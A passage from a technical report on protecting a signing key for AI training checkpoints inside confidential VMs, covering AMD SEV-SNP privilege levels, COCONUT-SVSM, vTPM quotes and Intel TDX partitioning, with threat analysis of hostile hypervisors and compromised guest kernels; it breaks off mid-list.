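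AMD's *Confidential Guest Services with Secure VM Service Module on SEV-SNP* (2022) describes how the VM is divided at boot. The hypervisor loads the SVSM at VMPL0 and the firmware at a less privileged level, and the launch measurement covers both. The VM starts in the SVSM, which accepts its own memory and creates a VMSA for the firmware at that level. Only then does the SVSM let the firmware run, so the boundary is in place before any other guest code runs.

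### A call from the guest kernel to VMPL0

AMD's specification defines calls for core tasks such as page validation, for attestation, for a virtual TPM (a software version of the security chip that stores keys), for interrupts and for firmware functions. It has no call for signing checkpoints, but a new one could follow the same procedure. A request to sign digest d₁ would go like this:

1. The guest kernel writes d₁ into a page that both VMPL0 and VMPL2 can access. The first bytes of this page form the calling area, which includes a one-byte pending flag.
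2. The kernel puts the number of the call in the register RAX and the address of d₁ in another register. It then sets the pending flag to 1.
3. The kernel executes VMGEXIT, an instruction that hands control to the hypervisor, with a request to run VMPL0. The processor saves the kernel's registers in the VMPL2 VMSA.
4. The hypervisor resumes the same virtual CPU from the VMPL0 VMSA, and the SVSM starts running.
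5. The SVSM clears a bit in the kernel's VMSA that the processor requires to be set. Until the SVSM restores the bit, the hypervisor can't resume the kernel on this virtual CPU.
6. The SVSM checks that the pending flag is 1 and that the kernel really stopped at a VMGEXIT instruction. It reads the request from the kernel's saved registers and signs d₁.
7. The SVSM writes the signature to the shared page and a result code to the kernel's saved RAX. It sets the pending flag to 0, restores the bit from step 5 and asks the hypervisor to run VMPL2.
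8. The kernel resumes. In one indivisible operation it sets the pending flag to 0 and reads the old value. If the old value was 0, the call is complete and RAX holds the result.

The digest and the signature stay in encrypted memory throughout. The hypervisor can detect that the VM switched levels and measure how long the call took, but it can't read or change the request. A signer in a second VM needs an encrypted connection to get the same protection.

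### What a hostile hypervisor can do to the call

The hypervisor can drop the call by resuming the kernel without running the SVSM. The kernel then finds the pending flag still at 1 and can retry or give up. Some boot firmware shuts down the VM instead. The hypervisor can't resume the kernel halfway through a call, so a flag of 1 means the SVSM never carried out the request, and a retry doesn't produce a second signature.

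The hypervisor can also run the SVSM without a call. The flag is then 0, so the SVSM returns without doing anything. If the hypervisor interrupts the kernel and runs the SVSM after the kernel has set the flag but before it reaches VMGEXIT, the check in step 6 detects this and the SVSM again does nothing.

In step 8, the kernel reads and clears the flag in one indivisible operation, which closes a smaller gap. If the kernel read the flag, found a 1 and then cleared it in a separate instruction, the hypervisor could try to run the SVSM between the two instructions. The kernel might then conclude that the call had failed even though the SVSM had executed it.

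A delay is harder to notice because the kernel's virtual CPU is stopped during the call, and neither the flag nor the result code shows how long the kernel waited. The kernel can compare the time before and after the call, but only if it can trust its clock. Asad and colleagues report that newer AMD processors offer a clock that the hypervisor can't skew.

The hypervisor can also permanently stop running VMPL0, just as it can shut down the whole VM. This would stop the checkpoint signer from producing signatures, which a verifier would notice, but it would not create false signatures.

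### Three pages and a kernel exploit

The running example includes three pages. Page K holds the private signing key, and page R is for requests. Page W holds 2,048 of the model's 70 billion weights, which the training software has copied from a GPU to main memory so it can save them. The guest kernel runs at VMPL2, and nothing runs at VMPL1 or VMPL3.

| Page | VMPL0 | VMPL1 | VMPL2 | VMPL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
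| K: signing key | Full access | None | None | None |
| R: requests | Full access | Full access | Full access | None |
| W: weights | Full access | Full access | Full access | None |

When an SVSM validates a page for VMPL2, it also opens that page to every more privileged level, so VMPL1 has access to R and W. An attacker could take over the guest kernel through a bug in the GPU driver.

The attacker maps K in the kernel's page tables and tries to read it. VMPL2 has no permission for the page, so the read fails and the processor reports a nested page fault to the hypervisor. Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview* lists bit 35 of the fault code as the bit that identifies a failed VMPL check. Even a hypervisor helping the attacker could not simply give it access by reassigning the page, because reassignment clears the validated bit.

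The attacker's other routes to K fail too. RMPADJUST can't raise VMPL2's own permissions, and PVALIDATE doesn't work below VMPL0. If the attacker asks the SVSM to validate K's address, the SVSM returns an error. Ordering the GPU to copy the page fails because the hardware that controls device access to memory also checks the RMP and blocks ordinary devices from all private pages. AMD's newer Trusted I/O feature lets approved devices reach private memory, so a designer who uses it must check which pages those devices can access.

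The attacker can write to page R, however, and can misuse the signer by submitting a digest of their choice through it. They can also change R from another virtual CPU while the SVSM is reading it. The SVSM should therefore copy each request into its own memory before checking it.

The attacker can also alter the weights in W before the training software hashes them, because VMPL2 needs write access to that page. Like a second VM, the levels thus prevent a compromised guest kernel from stealing the key. They don't prevent the kernel from misusing it.

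### What VMPL0 can do to the rest of the VM

The protection works in only one direction. VMPL0 can read and change everything at the lower levels, including the guest kernel's memory and saved registers, and no lower level can block that access.

The SVSM uses this power in ordinary calls, reading each request from the kernel's saved registers and writing the result there. One call in AMD's specification changes the kernel's page tables, stack pointer and instruction pointer at the kernel's request. In slides from 2022, AMD also proposed that the SVSM move a running VM to another server. The SVSM would encrypt the guest's pages for transport and make them read-only for the guest, so it could detect later changes and resend the affected pages.

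A developer who adds a signer to VMPL0 therefore takes on a new risk, because an attacker who exploits a bug in ring 0 there gets the signing key and can also alter the training run. Code in ring 3 is easier to contain. In NestedSGX, the enclaves' page tables don't include the guest kernel's memory, and the hardware doesn't let ring 3 code use RMPADJUST. Wang and colleagues also describe a variant that moves the enclaves to VMPL1 and the guest kernel to VMPL3, which would give a signer more privilege than the guest kernel but not VMPL0's powers.

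### What a switch costs

Wang and colleagues measured a round trip between the guest kernel's level and VMPL0 at about 19,400 processor cycles. Their server had two AMD EPYC 7543 processors, and the confidential VM had four virtual CPUs. At 2.8 GHz, the clock rate implied by their other measurements, the round trip takes about 7 microseconds. They used AMD's earlier SVSM code, not COCONUT-SVSM, and compiled it without optimisation, so the time may differ on a current system.

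A complete but empty call into one of their enclaves took 33,584 cycles, or 12 microseconds. The extra time went into emulating Intel's SGX instructions and running the SGX software library. An empty call takes about 1,500 microseconds in vSGX, an earlier system that puts the enclave in a second confidential VM. They took that figure from the vSGX paper because they could not reproduce the experiment.

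Either delay is negligible for a signer that receives one digest per checkpoint. At 7 microseconds each, the switches for 200 checkpoints would take 1.4 milliseconds in total. The delay would matter if the signer needed a separate call for each 4 KB page of the checkpoint. The 140 GB file has about 34 million such pages, so the switches alone would take nearly four minutes. AMD's page-validation call avoids a switch for every page by accepting a list of up to 511 pages at a time.

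The guest kernel should also handle most hypervisor requests itself to avoid frequent switches. Lendacky explains that an unmodified kernel could run below VMPL0 if the SVSM handled all of these requests, but each one would then pass through the hypervisor on the way to the SVSM and on the way back. He expects this to slow common operations, such as checking which features the processor has.

The hypervisor's design also affects how long a switch takes. Lendacky compares three ways to add the levels to KVM. The fastest keeps both levels in one virtual CPU object and switches between them inside the host's kernel. The other two use separate virtual CPU objects or separate VM objects, so every switch goes through QEMU, the user-space program that manages the VM. He considers this too slow for page validation and a virtual TPM, but it would be fast enough for a checkpoint signer. The first version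 he submitted to KVM's developers supported only two levels, and a VM with the SVSM at VMPL0, the signer at VMPL1 and the guest kernel at VMPL2 needs three.

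## A signing service inside COCONUT-SVSM

VMPL0's isolation is useful only if software runs there, and COCONUT-SVSM is the open-source project most likely to provide that software on AMD processors. It already includes a virtual TPM (vTPM) that can sign a digest with a key the guest kernel can't read. A developer could instead add a separate signing service, which would allow more control over what is signed but require new code in the SVSM and in Linux.

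### What COCONUT-SVSM provides

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor emulates devices for its VMs, including the TPM, which stores keys and records what software has booted. A confidential VM can't rely on a TPM that the host could tamper with, so COCONUT-SVSM moves such services into the VM's own encrypted memory.

The project began in 2022 and runs on QEMU and Microsoft's Hyper-V, among others (Garzarella and Steffen, 2025, *Updates on Coconut SVSM*). Its developers package the SVSM and the guest's firmware in a single file that defines the VM's initial memory. The firmware and Linux run at VMPL2.

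The SVSM's small Rust kernel runs in ring 0. Under COCONUT-SVSM's development plan, services run as user-mode processes in ring 3 by default, with exceptions only for strong reasons. A checkpoint signer would be one of these user-mode processes.

The guest calls the SVSM through numbered protocols, such as the one for the vTPM, and Linux needs drivers to use them. For operating systems without these drivers, the plan also includes a "paravisor" mode, in which the SVSM handles the special features of a confidential VM for the guest.

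### Three kinds of vTPM signature

A vTPM accepts the same commands as a physical TPM. The training software sends them through a Linux device file, and the guest kernel passes each one to VMPL0. The private keys stay at VMPL0, but the meaning of a signature depends on the type of key and command.

With an unrestricted signing key, the TPM signs any digest of the right length, which makes it a signing oracle. When the training software sends d₁, the TPM returns a signature that shows only that someone with access to the TPM submitted d₁. The developer can protect the key with a password, but a compromised guest kernel can read the password when the training software sends it.

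Using an unrestricted key for several purposes is also risky. A TPM issues signed reports about its own state. If the key that signs these reports also signed arbitrary digests, an attacker could write a false report, hash it and have the TPM sign the hash.

The TPM 2.0 specification prevents this with restricted signing keys, which sign only what the TPM itself has produced or hashed. Every report that the TPM composes starts with the same four bytes, and data from outside goes through an extra check:

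1. The training software sends the data to the TPM, which hashes it.
2. If the data doesn't start with the four reserved bytes, the TPM returns the digest with a ticket, a short code that only this TPM could have computed.
3. The software sends the digest and the ticket back, and the TPM signs the digest with the restricted key.

For a restricted key to sign the checkpoint's own digest, the software would have to send all 140 GB through the TPM, about a kilobyte at a time in the usual implementation. It would more likely send only the 32 bytes of d₁, which the TPM would hash before signing the result. From that signature, a verifier can tell that d₁ isn't a forged TPM report, but learns no more about the checkpoint than from the unrestricted key's signature.

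A quote is more useful. It is a report, signed with a restricted key, on the TPM's platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software can't write a chosen value to a PCR. It can only extend the register, which replaces the old value with a hash of that value and the new input. Suppose a register starts at zero and the first three checkpoints have the digests c₁, c₂ and c₃. The training software extends the register after each save:

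R₁ = SHA-256( 0, c₁ )
R₂ = SHA-256( R₁, c₂ )
R₃ = SHA-256( R₂, c₃ )

The verifier sends a random number and receives the three digests and a quote that covers both R₃ and the random number. It repeats the calculation and compares the result with R₃. If they match, the three digests are all those that have entered the register since the VM started, in the right order.

A compromised guest kernel can still extend the register with the digest of a false checkpoint, but it can't remove that digest. If a verifier receives a list that omits it, the final value they compute won't match the register's. An unrestricted key doesn't give this protection, because the verifier can't tell what else the TPM has signed.

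| Method | What the training VM sends | What a valid signature asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted key | A digest | Someone with access to the TPM submitted this digest |
| Restricted key | Data for the TPM to hash | The TPM hashed this data, which isn't a forged TPM report |
| Quote | A digest for the TPM to add to a register | The register has received exactly these digests, in this order, since it was last reset |

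The register must be one that only a restart can clear. Ordinary software can reset registers 16 and 23 on a standard TPM, so an attacker could erase a history kept in either. The quote also includes a clock reading, but a verifier shouldn't use it to date a checkpoint because COCONUT-SVSM's plan lists secure timekeeping as future work.

A TPM can also make a key usable only while certain registers hold expected values. Garzarella and Steffen's demonstration uses this feature to unlock a VM's disk only if the approved software has booted. The same condition on a checkpoint key would stop a modified guest kernel from using it, but not an attacker who exploits the approved kernel after boot, because an exploit in memory doesn't change the registers.

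### The ephemeral vTPM

*Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (Narayanan, Almási and colleagues, 2023) describes a vTPM that runs at VMPL0. The team started from AMD's earlier SVSM code, added Microsoft's reference TPM and the libraries it needs, and tested the result with Keylime, an open-source attestation system. At every boot, the vTPM makes new keys from the processor's random-number generator and puts a hash of its public identity key in an attestation report. It stores nothing on disk, so the host has no saved state to steal or replace.

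They ran four TPM commands 3,000 times each and compared the results with a vTPM that QEMU hosts outside the VM. Their own vTPM took about a fifth as long to produce a quote and a little over half as long to extend a register. Both designs need an exit to the hypervisor, but QEMU's vTPM also has to pass the command to a separate program on the host.

Their comparison with a physical TPM is harder to accept. The chip took 262 milliseconds for a quote and 9.4 milliseconds to extend a register, which they report as 25,000 and 3,900 times slower than their vTPM. Those ratios imply times of about 10 and 2.4 microseconds for the vTPM. The second is shorter than the 7 microseconds that Wang and colleagues measured for the switches alone on the same processor model, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong. Checkpoints are so rare that even the physical chip would be fast enough.

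### What a restart erases

An ephemeral vTPM loses its keys and registers whenever the VM restarts. The verifier then has to attest a new key, and the history in the register starts again from zero. Training jobs restart often, although an in-place update like ByteDance's would keep the VM running and preserve its keys. Red Hat's *confidential guest reset qemu hypervisor design choices and approach* explains that QEMU 11.0 can reset an SEV-SNP VM, whereas trying to reset one used to terminate it. An ephemeral vTPM still gets new keys after a reset.

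Narayanan and colleagues describe a way to carry secrets across restarts. The VM's owner creates an intermediate key outside the VM and encrypts the secrets under it. After each restart, the owner attests the new vTPM and sends it the intermediate key, encrypted so that only this vTPM can decrypt it.

This works well for a disk password but badly for a checkpoint key, because whoever holds the intermediate key can also decrypt the signing key. If the training operator holds it, they can sign anything on any computer. An outside auditor would have to hold the intermediate key instead.

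COCONUT-SVSM's developers are working on encrypted storage for the vTPM's state. In the design Garzarella and Steffen presented, the host stores the encrypted state but doesn't have the key. The SVSM sends an attestation report to a remote server early in boot, and the server returns the decryption key if the report is acceptable. The SVSM has no network software, so a small proxy on the host forwards the messages. They demonstrated loading a saved vTPM state this way.

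Persistence allows two new attacks. The host can supply an old copy of the state, which would set a signer's counter back. It can also start two VMs from the same copy, so that two signers share a key and can both issue signature number 21. Garzarella and Steffen suggest a boot counter against the first attack, and a server that accepts only one attestation per boot request against the second.

The September 2025 KVM Forum talk *COCONUT SVSM* promised an update on the stateful vTPM. The development plan still listed the storage layer as future work around then, and nobody seems to have announced a release that includes it since. So in late 2026, a designer should expect a new key at every restart.

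### A dedicated signing protocol

A dedicated signing service could check more about each request than a TPM does. No such protocol for checkpoints appears to exist, so the design below is hypothetical. It combines AMD's calling procedure with features of existing systems, and nobody has built or measured it.

At each boot, the signer creates a key pair for the Ed25519 signature scheme, and the SVSM has the public key attested. Each signature then covers a record of 176 bytes:

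| Field | Bytes | Supplied by | Signer's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and version | 16 | Signer | Fixed value |
| Run ID | 16 | Training VM | Same as in the first request since boot |
| Step number | 8 | Training VM | Higher than the parent's |
| Checkpoint digest | 32 | Training VM | None |
| Parent digest | 32 | Training VM | Signed by this signer since boot |
| Manifest digest | 32 | Training VM | None |
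| Counter | 8 | Signer | One more than in the last record |
| Hash of the previous record | 32 | Signer | Computed from its own copy |

The parent is the earlier checkpoint from which training continued. The manifest is a file listing the code version, data and settings. The label keeps anyone from passing off a checkpoint signature as some other kind of statement.

The training VM supplies 120 of the 176 bytes, and a request goes like this:

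1. A driver in the guest kernel writes the 120 bytes to page R and calls VMPL0 with the signing protocol's number.
2. The SVSM confirms that the address it received isn't in its own memory. It copies the request to VMPL0 and passes it to the signer.
3. The signer takes a lock, because each virtual CPU can make a call of its own and two calls must not get the same counter value.
4. If the request is identical to the last one it signed, the signer returns the old response. A driver that crashed before reading the response can therefore ask again without creating a second record.
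5. Otherwise, the signer makes the checks in the table and confirms that it has issued fewer than 300 records since boot. If a check fails, it returns an error code and leaves the counter alone.
6. The signer adds one to the counter, completes the record, signs it, stores a copy and releases the lock.
7. The SVSM writes the counter, the hash of the previous record and the 64-byte signature to page R. The response is 104 bytes long.

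To check parent checkpoints, the signer keeps the digest and step number of every checkpoint it has signed. Each record is 40 bytes, so 300 records take up 12 KB.

The parent field is there because training sometimes returns to an earlier checkpoint. Suppose the software saves every 2,000 steps and the signer has issued record 20 for step 40,000. The engineers then notice a spike in the loss, go back to step 38,000, skip a batch of data and train to step 40,000 again. If the signer required step numbers to rise, it would reject the new checkpoint. Because the request names the checkpoint from step 38,000 as the parent, the signer accepts it and issues record 21. The verifier then has two records for step 40,000 and can see that both continue from the same checkpoint.

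The signer has no list of parents immediately after a boot, so it makes an exception for the first request and accepts any parent. The verifier has to check that an earlier attested key signed that parent checkpoint.

A compromised guest kernel can easily get the signer to sign the digest of a backdoored model by naming a genuine parent and a plausible step number. The signer returns an error if the parent is unknown, but its checks ensure only that the records are consistent with one another, not that they are true. The limit of 300 records restricts how many false checkpoints an attacker can have signed. A limit of one record an hour would be tighter, but the signer can't enforce it without a trustworthy clock.

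A quote also preserves the order of the checkpoints, so the dedicated protocol's main benefits are that every checkpoint has a self-contained signed record and that the signer parses only one short, fixed-length request. A TPM's command set is much larger, so a compromised guest kernel has more potential bugs to exploit. But the vTPM works with existing Linux tools, while the protocol needs a new driver and a modified SVSM that someone has to maintain. For a first version, quotes are probably the better choice.

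### SVSM-KMS

In *SVSM-KMS*, Mei, Wang and Lin (2024) built a service structured much like this protocol. It manages encryption keys for Hadoop, a system for storing and processing large data sets, and keeps them at VMPL0, but it doesn't sign anything.

The researchers found no official example of a program calling an SVSM service, so they wrote their own kernel module. Each request has a short header, passed in five processor registers, and a body in shared memory. The guest kernel allocates the shared pages once, and both the application and the SVSM map them, so the service at VMPL0 can read what the application writes without copying it. Avoiding the copy would make almost no difference for a 120-byte request, but it would matter if the signer had to read the checkpoint itself.

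Mei and colleagues argue that nobody can intercept these messages, because only one application can map the shared pages at a time. This restriction keeps out other applications but not a compromised guest kernel, which can read the same pages.

Access control also runs at VMPL0. The service issues signed tokens to its users and keeps a list of who may use which key. But the prototype relies on an outside system to authenticate users, and it has no audit log. A guest kernel that steals a valid token can use the keys the token covers. A checkpoint signer that relied on such tokens would have the same problem.

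To keep its data across restarts, the service encrypts it with a key that AMD's Secure Processor derives for VMPL0, and the guest stores the encrypted file. No outside party needs to hold the key. Encryption alone doesn't let the service detect whether the guest later returns an old copy of the file, so a checkpoint signer that used this method would need another way to protect its counter.

The researchers sent 150 requests for each of 13 operations and compared SVSM-KMS's times with those of Hadoop's own key service. SVSM-KMS was faster for most operations when the client ran in the same VM. With a remote client, it was much slower for three operations, and the researchers attributed this to their implementation. Reading or writing an encrypted file took around two seconds with either service.

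### Veil

SVSM-KMS runs its whole service at VMPL0, so a serious bug in it could expose the rest of the VM. *Veil* (Ahmad, Ou and colleagues, 2023) divides the privileged code further. Its monitor runs at VMPL0, protected services at VMPL1, enclaves at VMPL2, and the operating system and its applications at VMPL3. If the signer were one of the protected services, an attacker who took it over still could not read the monitor's memory.

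Two of Veil's services would be useful alongside a signer. The first protects the guest kernel's code. It uses VMPL permissions to make that code read-only and to stop the kernel from executing data, and it checks the signature of every kernel module before loading it. An attacker with root access could then no longer take over the kernel by loading a module, but might still misuse the kernel's existing code. The check made a small test module 5.7% slower to load.

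Veil's other relevant service protects the system log. Before the kernel carries out an event that the user has marked as critical, it sends the log entry to VMPL1. Software at VMPL3 cannot change or delete the entry afterwards. If an attacker breaks into the kernel during training, the entries from before the break-in remain reliable and may show how it happened, which could help an investigator decide which checkpoint signatures to doubt. Later entries are unreliable because the compromised kernel writes them. The log must also be collected regularly. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that a machine produces about 1 GB a day, and they suggest reserving that much memory.

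Switching between the operating system and Veil's monitor took 7,135 cycles on average. Veil added about two seconds to the VM's boot time and slowed ordinary programs by less than 2% when they used none of its services. When Ahmad and colleagues attacked the prototype from the guest kernel by trying to overwrite the monitor's page tables and a protected module, the VM halted both times.

The prototype leaves out the monitor's cryptography, including the secure channel to the user. It is good evidence that the separation works and adds little overhead, but it doesn't test a service that holds a private key.

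### Running the signer in an enclave

An enclave would also keep the signer out of the SVSM's kernel, so a bug in the signer would not give an attacker control of the SVSM. NestedSGX runs enclaves at VMPL0. *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (Kariuki, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system, TEEvisor, that runs enclaves at VMPL1 and the guest kernel at VMPL2. TEEvisor can run programs written for Intel's SGX enclaves unmodified.

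TEEvisor builds on COCONUT-SVSM and has two parts that a checkpoint signer would need. It adds a new category of requests to COCONUT-SVSM's existing protocols, as a signing protocol would. Its monitor also creates a signing key pair at boot. An outside key server accepts the public key based on an attestation report, and the monitor then signs statements about enclaves with the private key.

Those statements are more informative than a TPM's signature over a submitted digest. The monitor measures each enclave as it loads, so its signature shows which program supplied the data. If a small enclave read and hashed the checkpoint, the signed statement would identify the code that computed the digest. The statement would identify only the program that passed the digest on if the enclave had received it from the training software.

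Entering an enclave took 9.7 microseconds, and producing a report inside one took 21.5. The longer delays that Kariuki and colleagues found in databases and web servers come mostly from constantly entering and leaving the enclave, which a signer would not do.

The enclave approach adds a lot of privileged code for one small service. TEEvisor's monitor has 11,500 lines, and a bug in the part that runs at VMPL0 would expose everything. An ordinary COCONUT-SVSM process would be simpler, if the project finishes the isolation between its processes and its kernel.

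| System | New code | Level of the protected code | Test processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral vTPM (Narayanan and colleagues) | 1,500 lines, plus third-party TPM and cryptography code | VMPL0 | Two AMD EPYC 7543 |
| SVSM-KMS (Mei and colleagues) | About 7,000 lines, over 4,000 of them at VMPL0 | VMPL0 | Two third-generation AMD EPYC |
| Veil (Ahmad and colleagues) | About 4,100 lines for the monitor and services | VMPL0, VMPL1 and VMPL2 | AMD EPYC 7313P |
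| TEEvisor (Kariuki and colleagues) | 11,500 lines for the monitor and 3,000 for the Linux driver | VMPL0 and VMPL1 | AMD EPYC 7313 |

### Unfinished isolation inside the SVSM

The vTPM, COCONUT-SVSM's first usable service, still runs in ring 0, but the development plan includes moving it to user mode, as the project's rule requires. Garzarella and Steffen describe it as C code from the TPM's reference implementation, with the OpenSSL library for cryptography. Rust doesn't protect that code against memory errors. An attacker who controls the guest kernel can send the vTPM any command, and a memory error in ring 0 could expose the signing keys and everything else in the VM.

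Moving the signer to ring 3 would not by itself protect its key. COCONUT-SVSM's kernel keeps a direct map, a set of page-table entries through which it can reach all the memory at VMPL0, so a kernel bug that leaks memory could leak a user-mode process's key. The plan calls for removing the direct map, which requires rewriting the memory allocator. It also proposes a security framework to limit the requests each process can make to the kernel.

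Another unfinished item is a record of which 4 KB pages the SVSM has already validated, which would prevent a hostile hypervisor from tricking it into validating a page twice. According to the plan, the hypervisor can also see anything the SVSM prints to the serial console, so a signer must keep secrets out of its error messages.

The plan was online in late 2025, and the developers may have completed some of these items since. Anyone who wants to put a signing key in COCONUT-SVSM should check the current code, especially the direct map.

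COCONUT-SVSM is also getting new TPM code. Red Hat's *[SVSM] review upstream cocoon-tpm codebase* is an internal task to examine a repository that supplies more and more of COCONUT-SVSM's code. One person wrote and maintains the whole repository. Red Hat wants a full review before relying on it, and a review would be just as sensible before using the code in a checkpoint signer.

### Linux, KVM and QEMU

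Linux can already run as a guest below VMPL0, though host-side support is less developed. *Linux 6.16 Could See AMD SEV-SNP SVSM vTPM Driver Merged* describes a driver that lets a Linux guest find and use an SVSM's vTPM.

KVM's developers call each privilege level of a VM a plane. *[PATCH 08/60] Documentation* (Bonzini, 2026) uses the term for AMD's VMPLs and for similar features from Intel, Microsoft and Arm. In June 2026, Rödel submitted *[PATCH 00/60] KVM Planes + SEV-SNP Support*, a series of 60 patches that add planes to KVM so that it can run COCONUT-SVSM at VMPL0 and Linux at VMPL2. One of the patches, from Lendacky and Rödel (2026), handles the guest's request to switch to the SVSM.

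The patches depend on another unfinished set that changes how the hypervisor delivers interrupts. Melody Wang (2026), who wrote that set, replied two days later that she was revising it and that nobody needed to review the current version.

QEMU needs changes too. Rödel's *[RFC PATCH 00/10] QEMU Support for KVM Planes* is a first version, published for comment in June and based on QEMU 11.0. It can start a confidential VM with COCONUT-SVSM and Linux, but the user has to specify which plane receives interrupts from devices. Rödel's *[PATCH 0/4] KVM* (2026), a separate set of KVM patches, loads the first virtual CPU's saved registers exactly as the VM's image file defines them. This matters for a signer because those registers are part of the launch measurement, and a verifier can't predict the measurement if KVM alters them.

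In August, *[RFC PATCH v1 0/5] VBS/VSM-on-KVM*, which adapts QEMU to a similar Microsoft feature, listed Rödel's patches as a separate prerequisite, so QEMU's main version still didn't include them. Kariuki and colleagues also tested on a special COCONUT-SVSM branch of Linux 6.11. They ran code at three levels, so the two-level limit in Lendacky's first KVM patches no longer applies to that branch.

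In July, the developers were also still discussing how planes should work. Rödel's patches assume that plane 0 is the most privileged. Bottomley (2026), who also helped design the ephemeral vTPM, objects to requiring a strict hierarchy. He argues that code guarding private keys does not need access to the whole guest, and that giving it that access risks a security breach. He would prefer planes that can close their memory to one another.

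AMD's hardware can't provide this isolation at VMPL0, which always has access to everything below it. A signer at VMPL1 could come closer, because the SVSM could deny VMPL1 access to the training software's pages and open only the request page. In a separate message, Bottomley notes that AMD's levels don't need separate address spaces in KVM, because the guest manages the protection itself. The dispute over address spaces mainly concerns Microsoft's feature, so it need not delay support for AMD.

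### Confidential GPUs below VMPL0

None of the four systems in the table was tested with a GPU, and COCONUT-SVSM's development plan has no item for one. Neither the tests nor the plan shows whether a GPU in confidential mode works when the guest kernel runs at VMPL2.

Running below VMPL0 affects a GPU driver in two ways. To exchange data with a device, the guest kernel may have to convert pages between encrypted and unencrypted, and it needs the SVSM's help to validate them. The GPU's interrupts also have to reach the right plane, and the interrupt patches were among the unfinished parts in June. A developer should test both with a real training job before designing a checkpoint signer around COCONUT-SVSM.

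## How Intel TDX partitioning holds a signer

Intel's TDX processors can also divide one confidential VM into parts, and switching between them doesn't have to go through the untrusted hypervisor. A developer could put the signer in a privileged manager and the training workload in a VM nested under it. This protects the key from a compromised guest kernel about as well as AMD's levels do, but the privileged code has to do more, and the open-source software is much less complete.

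### One trust domain, up to four VMs

Intel calls a confidential VM a trust domain. Intel's partitioning specification (2026) allows each trust domain to contain up to four VMs. One of them, the L1 VMM (layer 1 virtual machine monitor), manages the others, called L2 VMs. Intel designed partitioning mainly to support Virtual Secure Mode, a Microsoft technology that divides a VM in a similar way.

The TDX module is Intel software that sits between the trust domain and the host. It runs in a processor mode that the host can't enter, and every TDX user already has to trust it. Partitioning adds only the L1 VMM to the software that an L2 VM must trust.

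Each VM in the trust domain has its own secure page table, which maps guest physical addresses to the server's memory. All four VMs use the same guest physical addresses, so an address that refers to a page in L1 can't refer to a different private page in an L2 VM. L1 can read, write and execute every private page.

An L2 VM can't use a private page until L1 creates a page alias for it. The alias is an entry in the L2 VM's secure page table that points to the same physical page but has its own read, write and execute permissions. L1 creates, changes and removes aliases through a single TDX module function, which L2 VMs can't call.

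The host supplies the memory for these page tables but can't edit them. If a new alias needs another page of table space, the TDX module exits to the host, which adds the page, and L1's call then runs again. The host can stall the trust domain by refusing to add the page, but it can't give an L2 VM access to a page.

The host also chooses whether to map memory in pages of 4 KB, 2 MB or 1 GB, and an alias must have the same size as L1's mapping. To open enough memory for the example's 140 GB checkpoint, L1 would need 131 calls with 1 GB pages, about 67,000 with 2 MB pages and 34 million with 4 KB pages. Large pages are therefore better for the training VM's memory. The signer's request page should be 4 KB, because a 2 MB alias would also expose the memory around that page.

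### Entering an L2 VM and coming back

L1 runs an L2 VM in four steps:

1. L1 writes the L2 VM's general registers and next instruction address to a buffer in its own memory, then calls the TDX module.
2. The module saves L1's state, loads the L2 VM's state and starts it on the same virtual CPU.
3. The L2 VM runs until an event or an instruction causes an exit to the module.
4. The module checks the reason for the exit. If L1 should handle it, the module copies the L2 VM's registers back to the buffer and restores L1. L1's call from step 1 then returns with the exit reason.

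L1 handles most exits, including those caused by accesses to emulated devices and by the CPUID instruction, which reports the processor's features. The module handles some sensitive register accesses without involving L1, then resumes the L2 VM.

Some exits go directly to the host, including physical interrupts, hardware errors, and memory faults that only the host can resolve, such as an access to a page it has removed from the trust domain. An L2 VM can also call the host directly if L1 has enabled this.

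After a direct exit, the host normally resumes the L2 VM. It can set a flag to resume L1 instead, and L1 then receives a status code indicating that the host did so. The specification describes no flag for resuming L2 after interrupting L1. A host that interrupts L1 halfway through a signature therefore can't resume the training VM on that virtual CPU and skip the rest of the signing.

### A signing request from L2 to L1

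Suppose the signer runs in L1 and the training workload, including its guest kernel and GPU driver, runs in an L2 VM. Pages K, R and W have the same roles as in the AMD example. L1 creates aliases for R and W before it starts the training VM:

| Page | L1 VMM | Training VM before L1 creates aliases | Training VM during and after a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| K: signing key | Full access | None | None |
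| R: requests | Full access | None | Read and write |
| W: weights | Full access | None | Full access |

Intel doesn't define a call for signing checkpoints, so the L1 software would have to provide one. It could use the VMCALL instruction, which always causes an exit from an L2 VM to L1:

1. The guest kernel writes the digest d₁ to page R, puts the number of the signing call in a register and executes VMCALL.
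2. The TDX module saves the kernel's registers and returns control to L1.
3. L1 reads the call number, copies the request from page R to its own memory and checks it.
4. The signer signs d₁. L1 writes the signature to page R and a result code to the kernel's saved registers, and moves the saved instruction address past VMCALL.
5. L1 enters the L2 VM again, and the kernel reads the signature.

The page permissions stay the same throughout. The host isn't involved in the switch, although it can still delay the call if an interrupt gives it control between steps. AMD's calling procedure needs a pending flag because the hypervisor can resume the guest kernel without running the SVSM. Under TDX partitioning, the kernel can't continue past VMCALL until L1 has handled the exit.

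If an attacker takes over the guest kernel and tries to read K, the access fails because the training VM has no alias for that page. The TDX module reports the fault to L1, which can log the attempt or stop the training VM. On AMD, the processor reports the failed access to the hypervisor, which isn't required to pass the report on. On both platforms, the attacker can still change the weights in W or send a false digest through R.

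### How L1 must protect itself

Under Intel TDX partitioning, L1 must protect itself against untrusted L2 VMs, with help from the TDX module and the processor. The specification gives memory permissions as its example, but a signer's L1 must also handle several other things correctly.

L1's code for handling memory faults is the most obvious risk. Intel describes a typical L1 that adds an alias for a page only after an L2 VM tries to access the page and fails, then lets the VM try again. If L1 did this for any address, an attacker could get the signing key by trying to read page K. L1 needs a fixed list of the pages each L2 VM may have, and must refuse every other request.

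Addresses inside requests need the same check. L1 has full access to all private memory. Without the check, it would overwrite the key if the training VM gave K as the address for a signature, and it could copy the key into page R if the VM gave K as the source of data to return.

The TDX module restores only part of an L2 VM's state when it enters the VM, and leaves L1 to save and restore the rest, including extended state such as the vector registers. Cryptographic code often uses vector registers for speed, so if L1 signed a checkpoint and then entered the training VM without restoring that VM's values, the guest kernel might find traces of the key in the registers.

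Taking back a page is harder than granting it, because the processor caches address translations. Suppose L1 wants to turn a page that the training VM has been using into private storage for the signer. Removing the alias isn't enough, since another virtual CPU may still have the old translation and be able to write to the page. L1 has to:

1. Ask the host to interrupt every virtual CPU in the trust domain and resume each one in L1.
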